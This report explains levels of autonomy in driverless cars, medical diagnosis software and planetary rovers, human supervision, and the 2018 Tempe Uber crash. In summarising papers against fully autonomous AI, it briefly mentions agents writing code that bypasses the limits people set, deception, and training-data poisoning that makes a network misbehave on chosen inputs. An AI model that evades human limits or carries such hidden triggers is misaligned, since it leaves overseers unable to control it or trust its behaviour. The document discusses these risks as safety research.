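# AI systems that operate without human input: driverless cars, medicine and exploration

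## What it means for a machine to operate without human input

Autonomous operation means that a system carries out a whole task, including its decisions, without a person directing or approving each action. Space agencies and ocean scientists adopted it early because radio signals take minutes to reach another planet and barely travel through seawater. More recently, companies have brought it into ordinary services such as driverless taxis, medical tests that return a result before any doctor has seen the image, and software that renews prescriptions. People commonly call all of these systems "autonomous", but engineers, standards bodies and regulators define the word in conflicting ways, so the same machine can meet one definition and fail another.

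Three examples show how machines differ in who acts, who watches and who could stop them in time.

In several American cities, passengers can order a taxi with no one in the driver's seat from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. Software steers, brakes and assesses whether a gap in traffic is wide enough, and the passenger does not have to watch the road. Company staff can advise the car from a distance. AVSC (2026), an industry safety consortium, regards this practice, called remote assistance, as an important support for such fleets. But if a cyclist swerves in front of the car, the software has to brake on its own because neither the passenger nor the remote adviser can react fast enough.

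In a family doctor's office, a member of staff photographs the retinas of a patient with diabetes, and software then checks the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first test of this kind in 2018. The staff member makes no diagnosis, and no eye specialist reviews the photographs before the result stands. Mistakes are less urgent than in a driverless car, because the disease usually develops over months and years and a later examination could correct them. A patient whom the software wrongly refers to a specialist will be examined again, but one whom it wrongly clears may have no reason to return before the next routine test.

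Engineers on Earth give NASA's Perseverance rover a destination on Mars, and the rover maps the ground ahead with its cameras and chooses a route around the rocks. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between the planets, depending on their positions. Engineers therefore can't watch the rover live or react in time when a wheel is on a bad slope, so any system that stops the rover quickly has to be on board.

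### Automation and autonomy

Whether anyone is at the controls is a poor guide to how much a machine decides. Copenhagen's metro has run trains without drivers since 2002, but unlike a robotaxi, each train follows a fixed route and timetable on its own track, where it does not meet pedestrians or other drivers. It has to keep its distance from the train ahead, stop in the right place and open its doors. Staff in a control room handle most of the rest.

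The metro is highly automated, since machines do the driver's work, but it has little autonomy, meaning the ability to decide for itself what to do next. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Baker and Phillips (2025) decline to define autonomy, but they describe a continuous scale from the pure automation of repetitive tasks to complete autonomy. They also distinguish control engineering, which concerns how a machine carries out a movement, from autonomy, which concerns what it should do, when and where. Planners have already made nearly all of those latter decisions for the metro, whereas a robotaxi's software has to make many of them at every junction.

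International standards bodies define autonomy much more strictly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) is meant to give the field a common vocabulary. *Autonomous systems*, an explainer from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, reproduces its definition, under which an autonomous system is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. On this reading, a system would have to be able to change its destination, and not only its route, or take on a kind of work that nobody gave it.

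None of the three opening cases clearly sets its own goals. The robotaxi goes where the passenger asks, within an area the company chose. The eye test cannot switch to looking for a different disease or start screening children. The rover comes closest, since some of its software also selects rocks for study, but it uses criteria sent by scientists. Even a driverless car that drove perfectly could do so without setting its own goal. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the familiar Levels 0 to 5 of driving automation, includes steering, speed control, watching the road and planning manoeuvres in the "dynamic driving task", but excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel.

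A robotaxi sometimes leaves its intended domain, because SAE International allows a car to operate outside it for a while on the way to a safe stop. Engineers planned that manoeuvre too, and the car's purpose stays the same.

European machinery law defines autonomy more loosely. According to bidt, it treats mobile machinery as autonomous if the machine has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. bidt reasonably objects that, under this wording, a machine whose safety function breaks down is no longer autonomous, when it would be more natural to call it unsafe.

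SAE International, an engineers' association, has a different complaint, and its advice in 2021 was to avoid the word. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technically equivalent edition of J3016, lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms, together with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". The drafters' reason was that robotics researchers had long kept "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to decide independently. Casual use then stretched it to cover any automated vehicle, which hides whether the vehicle depends on outside communication for important functions. An engineer interviewed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) said that the word had been "not appropriate from our engineering perspective" since the first edition. (The magazine is SAE's own, and its title shows how far the advice has carried.)

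ISO/IEC's definition concerns who sets the goal, while SAE's complaint is mainly about hidden dependence on outside help. A rover that drives for an hour with no contact is independent in SAE's sense but doesn't meet ISO/IEC's definition. Almost nothing in use today does, so this report uses the more practical sense given at the start, in which a system carries out a whole task, including the decisions, with no person directing or approving each step. People can still choose the goal and the setting. They can also help occasionally, and the amount of help can then be measured.

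### The scales of automation

The best-known early scale of automation comes from undersea work. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, wrote *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* about robots that an operator on a ship controlled through a slow, narrow data link. Because the link was so limited, it made sense to let a computer on the vehicle make some decisions, and they set out ten ways for the person and the computer to share a decision.

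At Level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at Level 2, a short list at Level 3, and a single suggestion at Level 4. At Level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at Level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From Level 7 upward the computer acts without consulting the person. It always reports afterwards at Level 7, reports only on request at Level 8, and reports at its own discretion at Level 9. At Level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

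The scale measures authority over one decision and the information that comes with it. It does not cover the conditions in which the machine works or what happens when the machine breaks.

A single scale of automation also combines different kinds of work. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, splits a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it) and argues that designers can automate each to a different degree. In the eye test, a person gathers the information by taking the photographs, and software analyses them and chooses between referral and a later retest. People do the rest, because the patient has to book and attend the appointment. A single number for the whole test would hide that the software has full authority over two functions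 and very little over the other two.

The SAE scale divides the work differently again, by the role that designers give to the human driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the September 2026 revision of J3016, has new short descriptions of the levels:

- Level 0 has no driving automation.
- Level 1 supports the driver with steering or speed, under continual supervision.
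- Level 2 supports the driver with both, again under continual supervision.
- Level 3 drives by itself under defined conditions, but a person has to drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.
- Level 4 drives by itself under defined conditions, and nobody has to take over to reduce the risk.
- Level 5 drives by itself in all conditions in which humans can drive.

The "defined conditions" are the operational design domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and times of day for which engineers designed the system. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, classifies Waymo's taxis as Level 4, which differs from Level 5 in having a limited domain. Systems in other fields have domains too. An automated eye test is designed for certain patients and cameras, a rover for certain slopes and soils, and the metro for its own track.

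Level 3 and Level 4 systems differ in their fallback, which is what a system does when it fails or leaves its domain. At Level 3, according to SAE International, the system may alert a person, keep driving for at least several seconds, and then rely on them to drive on or stop. If nobody responds, a separate function of the vehicle may bring it to a controlled stop in its path. At Level 4, the driving system itself must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. SAE International's example is a city vehicle that breaks down, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves when the shoulder is clear, but they remain at Level 3 because they cannot always do so within their domain. Designers of a Level 4 car may prevent the people inside from taking over if that reduces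 the risk of a crash.

It is less clear how safe the stop has to be. SAE International allows the minimal risk condition to be anything from stopping in the current lane to driving back to the depot, though a car stopped in a fast lane is at greater risk than one at the depot. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous and adds that summaries of the levels are often wrong.

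Levels 2 and 3 differ in who has to watch the road, so a very skilful system that needs a driver's constant attention is still at Level 2. The most common mistake is to read the levels as a score for how good the car is. Chinese carmakers have advertised "L2.9" driving, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, as if a slightly more skilful car would reach Level 3, but no such level as 2.9 exists. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one vehicle can be at Level 2 on a city street and at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam.

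Other fields have borrowed the numbering. *Medical robotics*, a 2017 paper by Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues, proposed a scale for surgical robots. At Level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's hand movements, and at Level 1 it gives some guidance or support. At Level 2 it performs a set task, such as sewing a row of stitches, once the surgeon starts it. At Level 3 it proposes a strategy for the surgeon to choose or approve. At Level 4 it makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises, and at Level 5 it performs the whole operation alone.

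Baker and Phillips built their spacecraft scale on the same pattern, to explain satellites to lawmakers and the public. At Level 0, people on the ground command everything, except that the craft can put itself into safe mode, a protective state in which it waits for instructions. At Level 1, it keeps those people informed of its situation, and at Level 2 it also forecasts risks and drafts plans to deal with them. At Level 3, it may carry out those plans without approval, but it still needs approval for the mission's main actions. At Level 4, it takes those actions without approval too and reports back, and at Level 5 it sets its own mission parameters.

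The same level number means different things in different fields. At Level 4, a doctor supervises a surgical robot, staff review a spacecraft's decisions on a regular schedule, and a car needs no one. At Level 5, a spacecraft sets its own mission, which seems to satisfy ISO/IEC's strict definition, while a car still goes where the passenger sends it.

The scales for cars and spacecraft differ most over fallback, the means of reaching a safe state when something goes wrong. Cars are guaranteed an automatic fallback only at Level 4, near the top of their scale, while spacecraft have one at Level 0. This is because a driver sat within reach of the brake for most of motoring history, whereas a satellite that loses power cannot wait for the next contact with the ground. A machine can therefore, like most spacecraft so far, be very good at protecting itself but have almost no authority over its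 work.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from what a machine is able to do, although all these scales can give the impression that better machines naturally reach higher levels. They write about software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, but the argument is general. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. An agent that must consult its user before each action therefore has low autonomy, even if it is highly capable. A program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with no one checking it.

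Their scale has five levels, which they name after the role left to the user:

- The operator makes the plans and the decisions, and calls on the agent for help.
- The collaborator shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over any part.
- The consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
- The approver steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
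- The observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of an agent that a person only observes outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions, such as work so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse, or a closed environment where mistakes cannot spread.

Some researchers do not separate autonomy from ability. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) list autonomy as one of five dimensions for evaluating agents and describe it as a capacity to operate without external guidance. The choice of definition affects testing. If autonomy is a capacity, an examiner can measure it by leaving the system alone and seeing how far it gets. If it is a design decision, the examiner has to look at what the system does when a person is available and whether that person can intervene.

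Feng and colleagues do not quite keep autonomy and ability separate themselves. In their proposed test, an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. Examiners then increase human involvement until the agent passes, and the least involvement it needs determines its level of autonomy. But how well an agent manages without help depends heavily on its ability, so upgrading the underlying model could raise the agent's level without any change to its design.

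SAE International defines its levels of driving automation mostly by the role that designers intend for the person, whatever the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. Level 4 also requires capability, because the car must be able to perform its own fallback. This suggests that capability limits how much autonomy is safe, and designers decide how much of that autonomy to use. Designers can also make the task easier. Feng and colleagues note that a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. The engineers of the Copenhagen metro, for example, built a railway with no road traffic on it, so they did not need software that understands traffic.

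### In, on and out of the loop

The remaining terms describe people's role while the system works. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) defines them for power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so it carries on even if that person falls asleep. The paper treats this distinction as crucial, since approval is part of the decision and supervision is only a chance to override it.

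A human is out of the loop when a system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene in time. Sharma and Pursiainen define this mode slightly differently, by the absence of routine intervention, and give the example of balancing a power grid within milliseconds, which is too fast for people. The definition itself should include speed, because engineers who receive a rover's data twenty minutes late are out of the loop however closely they study it. To supervise a machine, a person needs to see what it is doing and have a working control and enough time to use it. A person who lacks any one of these is out of the loop, even if formally assigned to supervise.

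Sharma and Pursiainen add a fourth mode, human in command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the rules for calling in help, and the machine works within them. People can be in command of a machine while they are out of the loop. All three opening cases fit this mode, which is why none of them is autonomous in ISO/IEC's strict sense.

One system can also combine several modes. When a robotaxi brakes for a cyclist, every human is out of the loop. When it stops at a blocked road and waits for a remote assistant's answer, that assistant is briefly close to being in the loop. In the eye test, people are out of the loop when the software reads the photographs but back in it for any treatment, because a specialist has to examine the patient first. That examination protects only the patients the software refers, not those it wrongly clears.

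The table adds a Level 2 supervised driving system, the kind many private cars now have, and applies the three opening questions to all four machines.

| System | Who acts? | Who watches? | Who could stop it in time? | Position of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving system (SAE Level 2) | Software steers and controls speed; the driver does the rest | The driver, continually | The driver, if attentive | On the loop |
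| Robotaxi (SAE Level 4) | Software does all the driving | No one has to; remote staff help on request | In an emergency, only the software | Out of the loop in an emergency; close to in the loop when the car waits for advice |
| Autonomous eye test | Software reads the photographs that a staff member takes | No specialist, before the result stands | A specialist, after a referral; possibly no one, after a false all-clear | Out of the loop for the result; in the loop for treatment |
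| Mars rover | Onboard software picks the path to a goal that engineers set | Engineers, after a delay of minutes or more | Only the rover's own fault protection | Out of the loop during the drive; in command of the goal |

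## Three views on whether a person should stay in control

People who debate robotaxis, automated diagnosis and planetary rovers usually take one of three positions. Some would remove the human driver or clinician once tests show that the machine does the task at least as well. Others would always keep someone who can step in. A third group, largely engineers and historians of technology, thinks this is the wrong question, because automation changes people's jobs within these systems but never removes people from them.

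### Removing the person

Supporters of the first position begin by pointing out that people do some of these tasks badly. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. According to *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article from the US policy research organisation RAND, human error causes over 90 percent of crashes, through speeding, misjudging other drivers or driving while impaired. In medicine, supporters more often point to a shortage of available clinicians, which causes patients to miss an examination or run out of tablets.

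Waymo makes the road-safety case for its taxis. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind the eye test that the FDA authorised in 2018, argues from scarcity, and so do the founders of Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in a pilot in Utah. Their reasoning has a common structure:

1. People make serious mistakes at these tasks, or too few qualified people are available to do them.
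2. Within a defined operational design domain, testing can show that a machine does the task at least as well as people do.
3. Once a machine meets that standard, a compulsory human check adds cost and delay and prevents little harm.
4. While regulators wait for a better machine, people go on dying or go untreated.
5. The person should therefore go, for that task and within that domain.

Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety regulator, put the fourth premise this way in 2016: "If we wait for perfect, we'll be waiting for a very, very long time."

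Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND built a model to estimate how such a wait would affect road deaths. They compared a policy that lets people buy automated cars once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. The number of deaths automated cars prevent each year depends mainly on their share of all miles driven and how much safer they are per mile. As a rough illustration, cars that were 10 percent safer and covered 5 percent of miles would have prevented about 0.5 percent of road deaths in 2016, or fewer than 200. Cars that were 90 percent safer and covered 80 percent of miles would have prevented 72 percent, or more than 26,000. Early release therefore saves few lives at first, and most of its benefit comes from reaching wide use of much safer cars sooner.

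Kalra and Groves assume that early release does bring that stage forward. They argue that driving software improves largely through experience of varied roads and weather, so it will improve faster with a large fleet than with a small one that has safety drivers on board. Nobody knew how fast buyers would switch, how much extra driving the cars would encourage or how far ordinary cars would improve in the meantime, so they varied these and other assumptions across 500 possible futures.

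RAND found that, in the long run, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions it explored. The results ranged from a similar number of deaths to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short run, early release did better in "nearly all conditions", according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Early release could do worse if, for example, it led people to drive more. Driving about 11 percent further would cancel out the benefit of a car that is 10 percent safer per mile.

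RAND worked through two of the futures in detail:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10 percent better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Automated cars cover 80 percent of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The cars become nearly perfect only five years apart, so most of the gap in lives saved seems to come from the extra twenty years in which buyers replace their old cars. Waiting would lose fewer lives if good automated cars could spread quickly once available. In practice, nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and companies introduced the technology through taxi fleets, which don't depend on millions of separate purchases.

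The model also supports the fourth premise much better than the third. Its policies differ in when automated cars go on sale, not in whether a human supervises them. Somebody could therefore accept every figure and still want a person at the wheel. Supporters of early release who also want to remove the person need a further argument that supervision does little good or costs too much.

Kalra herself drew a cautious conclusion. She warned that one crash could set off a backlash big enough to halt the industry, and put the right policy "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She and Groves added that nobody had an accepted method for telling when a car had reached either standard, which is a problem for the second premise. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence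 on the work.)

The meaning of "at least as well" also depends on what the system is compared with. A robotaxi usually replaces a human driver, but an automated eye test is often given to patients who would otherwise have no examination. The test could do these patients a lot of good even if it were somewhat worse than a specialist. It could also do harm if clinics used it to replace specialists whom patients can already reach.

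### Keeping someone able to intervene

Supporters of the second position point out that testers can only try the situations they have thought of. The American Medical Association, the largest association of US doctors, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", because it wants the technology to assist doctors and leave the decisions with them. The general case is as follows:

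1. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and a machine may fail badly in one they missed.
2. People understand context and purpose better than the machine does, so they can notice when it is doing the wrong thing.
3. An uncorrected error can grow, or recur in every copy of the same software.
4. When someone gets hurt, a person must answer for it, and it is only fair to blame a person who could have acted.
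5. Somebody should therefore stay able to intervene wherever a mistake could do serious harm.

The conclusion allows for a human either in the loop or on it.

Two papers from 2025 make the fullest argument, though neither is mainly about cars or medical devices. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviews the software agents on the market at the time and sorts their benefits and risks under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. It ranks agents on five levels. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that developers wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool and how to use it, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and only agents at this level count as "fully autonomous"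 in the paper.

Mistakes matter more as a system moves up this scale. At the third level, an inaccurate model may pick the wrong tool. At the fourth, an error in one step carries into the next. At the fifth, the agent may write code that bypasses the limits people set, and actions that are safe one at a time may cause harm together. The team found "no clear benefit" in the fifth level and many foreseeable harms, while systems that keep some human control offered a better balance of benefits and risks.

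Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles in flight. Bomber crews ran to their stations before staff compared separate warning systems and found the error. Staff could correct it because they had a second source of information and time to consult it, while someone supervising a car at speed has far less of both.

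In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) borrow a three-level scale of autonomy. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to a changing environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They define a fully autonomous AI as one at the third level with no responsible human oversight. "We are not against autonomous AI but fully autonomous AI," they write. They give 12 arguments against it, including existential threat, deception, biased training data, security, job losses and blind trust, and answer six objections.

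Neither definition fits the machines in this debate. The eye test would be at Mitchell and colleagues' second level, since its software only chooses between outcomes that developers set in advance. A robotaxi would be at the second of Adewumi and colleagues' three levels, because it adapts to traffic but someone else chooses the destination. Arguments about machines that rewrite their own code, change their goals or hide their intentions are therefore weak objections to either machine.

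Several of the other arguments do carry over. Adewumi and colleagues cite research in which commercial facial recognition was much less accurate for some races and genders than for others. A retinal test could have the same fault if its developers trained it on too few groups of patients. They also cite experiments in which a small number of altered training examples, sometimes fewer than 50, made a neural network misbehave on chosen inputs while it performed normally on the rest. Many systems that read medical images are neural networks. The worry about errors that build on one another applies more to a robotaxi, which makes a long chain of decisions, than to a test that gives one answer. Mitchell and colleagues also name autonomous surgery as a use in which a faulty safeguard could lead to deaths.

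These arguments show that narrow devices need checks, but the checks don't have to involve a person watching in real time. Developers could test a retinal reader on more groups of patients before release, or have specialists re-examine a sample of its results each week. Adewumi and colleagues let the people who build and use each system choose the form of oversight, so a supporter of the first position could accept much of what they ask for.

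The paper is less persuasive where it answers the complaint that people slow things down. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people makes them redundant and takes away their sense of value. Elsewhere they recommend human oversight even where full automation would be possible and profitable, partly to give workers time to retrain. These harms to workers are real, but they are weak grounds for making a patient wait for a diagnosis that a machine could safely give today.

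Both papers raise a problem for their own conclusion. Adewumi and colleagues warn that users come to accept a machine's decisions without checking them, and Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to trust a wrong answer from a system that is usually right. Supervisors are users too, and if familiarity also dulls their judgement, the second premise may hold for an alert supervisor on the first day but fail for the same person a year later. Those who favour oversight then have to explain how to keep supervisors alert. The papers call for better override controls and better-designed collaboration, but do not show that these would be enough.

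### Moving the person elsewhere

The third position owes a good deal to people who worked on machines in remote places. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015), an excerpt from the book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, describes how David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, went looking for a job at the Deep Submergence Laboratory in Woods Hole in 1988. In the book, Mindell draws on robots in the sea, air, war and space, and attacks three beliefs he regards as myths.

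Three myths about automation are linear progress, replacement and full autonomy. Linear progress, as the blogger Quional summarizes it, is the idea that technology moves from direct control to remote operation and then to full autonomy. Replacement is the idea that a machine takes over a human job and leaves the rest of the work unchanged. In a review of *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Hathaway quotes Mindell's view that automation "transforms but does not eliminate" human involvement. A talk on the same myths, transcribed by VoiceTube, goes further: "the machine that operates entirely independently of human direction is a useless machine."

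The argument, as Mindell and others who share his view make it, goes roughly like this:

1. People give a machine its purpose, set its limits and build the surroundings in which it works.
2. Every machine is competent only within certain conditions, and when those change, people have to adapt it or take over.
3. Automating one part of a job creates other work, such as monitoring, maintenance, remote support and analysis.
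4. Only people can take responsibility for what happens.
5. The useful question is therefore which people do which parts of the work, and whether they have the information and controls to do it.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) splits autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. People trust a machine too much when it has a lot of freedom but little ability, and underuse it when the reverse is true. The paper gives the early Mars rovers as an example of underuse, because NASA had a large team of engineers manage them closely for fear of an expensive failure. A machine with little of either places a heavy burden on its operators.

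Making a machine both more capable and more independent creates another problem, because the people who work alongside it often cannot tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore want engineers to build machines that can communicate and work in a team, as well as making them more capable. They also doubt that any machine is self-sufficient in every setting. A household thermostat, for example, can control the temperature on its own inside a house but not outdoors in Antarctica.

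They also reject the idea that a machine simply substitutes for a person. When designers automate part of a task, the people around it need new skills and face new kinds of failure. Any spare capacity also tends to disappear because managers use it to demand more work at a faster pace, which the paper calls the law of stretched systems.

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes how military drones came to need many people to run them. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85, day and night, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol. Although the aircraft had no pilot on board, calling the operation "unmanned" was badly misleading. The board blames demand that outgrew the design, so the figure shows what can happen to an automated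 system under pressure, not a normal ratio of people to machines.

The board argued that humans supervise all such systems "to some degree" and that, like soldiers, none is fully autonomous. It advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy because they draw attention to the computer rather than to its partnership with the operator. It also concluded that the armed forces were underusing automatic landing, route planning and the ability of a drone to fly home when it loses contact.

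Mindell was more sceptical about cars. CIO's *Cars should never be fully driverless, MIT prof says* reports that he argued from history. NASA first planned the Apollo moon missions as fully automated flights with the astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling many critical functions. He said total automation had "proven to be a loser of an approach" in other fields. WBUR's *Why The Future Of Driverless Cars Is Not So Driverless* (2015) gives another of his reasons, that people are better at correcting mistakes than is commonly realised. According to IEEE Spectrum, he hoped to see mostly self-driving cars that still kept humans involved, so his view on cars overlaps with the second position.

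Taxis with nobody in the driver's seat now carry paying passengers, which counts against Mindell's prediction that this approach would fail but does not refute his broader claim about human involvement. He told MIT News that researchers who want full autonomy overlook the many human intentions built into a machine and the infrastructure around it. A robotaxi still depends on engineers, depots and remote assistants.

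This broader claim is hard to refute, partly because so little has to be true for it to hold. Nobody who wants to remove the driver believes that robotaxis design or repair themselves. But an engineer who studies the crash data later cannot protect the cyclist in front of the car. The amount of work that moves elsewhere matters too. If one remote assistant could serve a hundred cars, automation would still have transformed human involvement without eliminating it, but most of the drivers would be gone. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves accept that minimising human involvement can make sense in some settings, such as certain factory jobs.

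The claim is more useful in practice as a warning about design. A company that thinks it has removed people from a system may neglect the ones who remain. It may give a remote assistant a poor view of the road, or give a clinic no way to query a result. It may also omit these people's wages from its estimate of the system's cost.

### Where the views part

Supporters of all three positions could agree that a robotaxi needs engineers, an eye test needs some form of checking and a rover must brake on its own. They disagree over six questions, and evidence can at least partly answer most of them.

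- Do human supervisors help? The second position depends on their catching enough mistakes to justify the cost. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have overruled it, would weaken that case. It would help the first position only if supervision also proved hard to improve, since Bradshaw and colleagues would blame a machine that gives the supervisor too little to go on.

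- How much human help remains? Mindell expects a lot, and a company that wants to remove the driver needs the amount to be small, at least per mile or per patient. The kind of help matters as well as the number of staff, because a person who answers an occasional question about a blocked road is doing a different job from one who steers.

- Can anyone show that a machine is safe enough before releasing it widely? Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a small fleet can drive for a long time without settling the matter. Waymo publishes comparisons with human drivers, but the answer also depends on which drivers, roads and crashes the comparison includes, and on how much the software has changed since the miles in question.

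- Do machines fail in the same way as people? If they make the same mistakes less often, a lower overall rate of harm is a good reason to remove the person. If they fail in ways that a person would easily have avoided, or if one fault affects a whole fleet on the same day, an average can hide a serious danger.

- What should happen where nobody can intervene in time? Radio delay rules out a live supervisor for a rover on Mars, so those who insist on one must either make an exception or give up the mission. Success there is only a limited guide to city streets, since a rover moves slowly and has no pedestrians to hit.

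- Who answers for harm? Supporters of removing the person can hold the company responsible in place of the driver or doctor. Those who want a human supervisor usually want that person to carry some of the responsibility, which is fair only if the supervisor had a real chance to prevent the harm. Bradshaw and colleagues insist that responsibility always rests with people, but that leaves open whether it should fall on the engineer, the operator, the clinic or the executive who decided to release the machine.

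## Whether human supervisors catch a machine's mistakes

A person supervising a machine has to notice when it goes wrong and act in time. Psychologists doubted that people could do this reliably long before robotaxis were available. Researchers have since tested whether drivers and doctors can, with mixed results.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators look after industrial equipment from a control room. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator with the tasks they cannot automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

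Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. An expert who has only been watching may do the same, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire them.

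The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. A sudden failure leaves no time for this. The failure is also likely to be unusual and require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average, but months of only watching have weakened that skill.

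Supervisors also have trouble staying attentive. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

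Even an alert operator may be unable to check a computer's decisions. If the computer works faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, Bainbridge wrote, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The operator can only judge whether the output looks acceptable, but the company probably installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

The argument in her paper rests on other people's studies, most of which were about dials and control panels. A driver has much more to look at, so the half-hour limit may not apply on the road. But others can test her prediction that people will supervise a machine less well as it becomes more reliable.

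### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, with a safety driver behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

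| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
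| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
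| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver steers | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake hard. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but no sound or light prompted her. If the strongest braking the software was allowed to use could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

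The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The board gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because of her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Automation complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. (Naming the nearest operator first is a common outcome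 after such crashes, and a contested one.)

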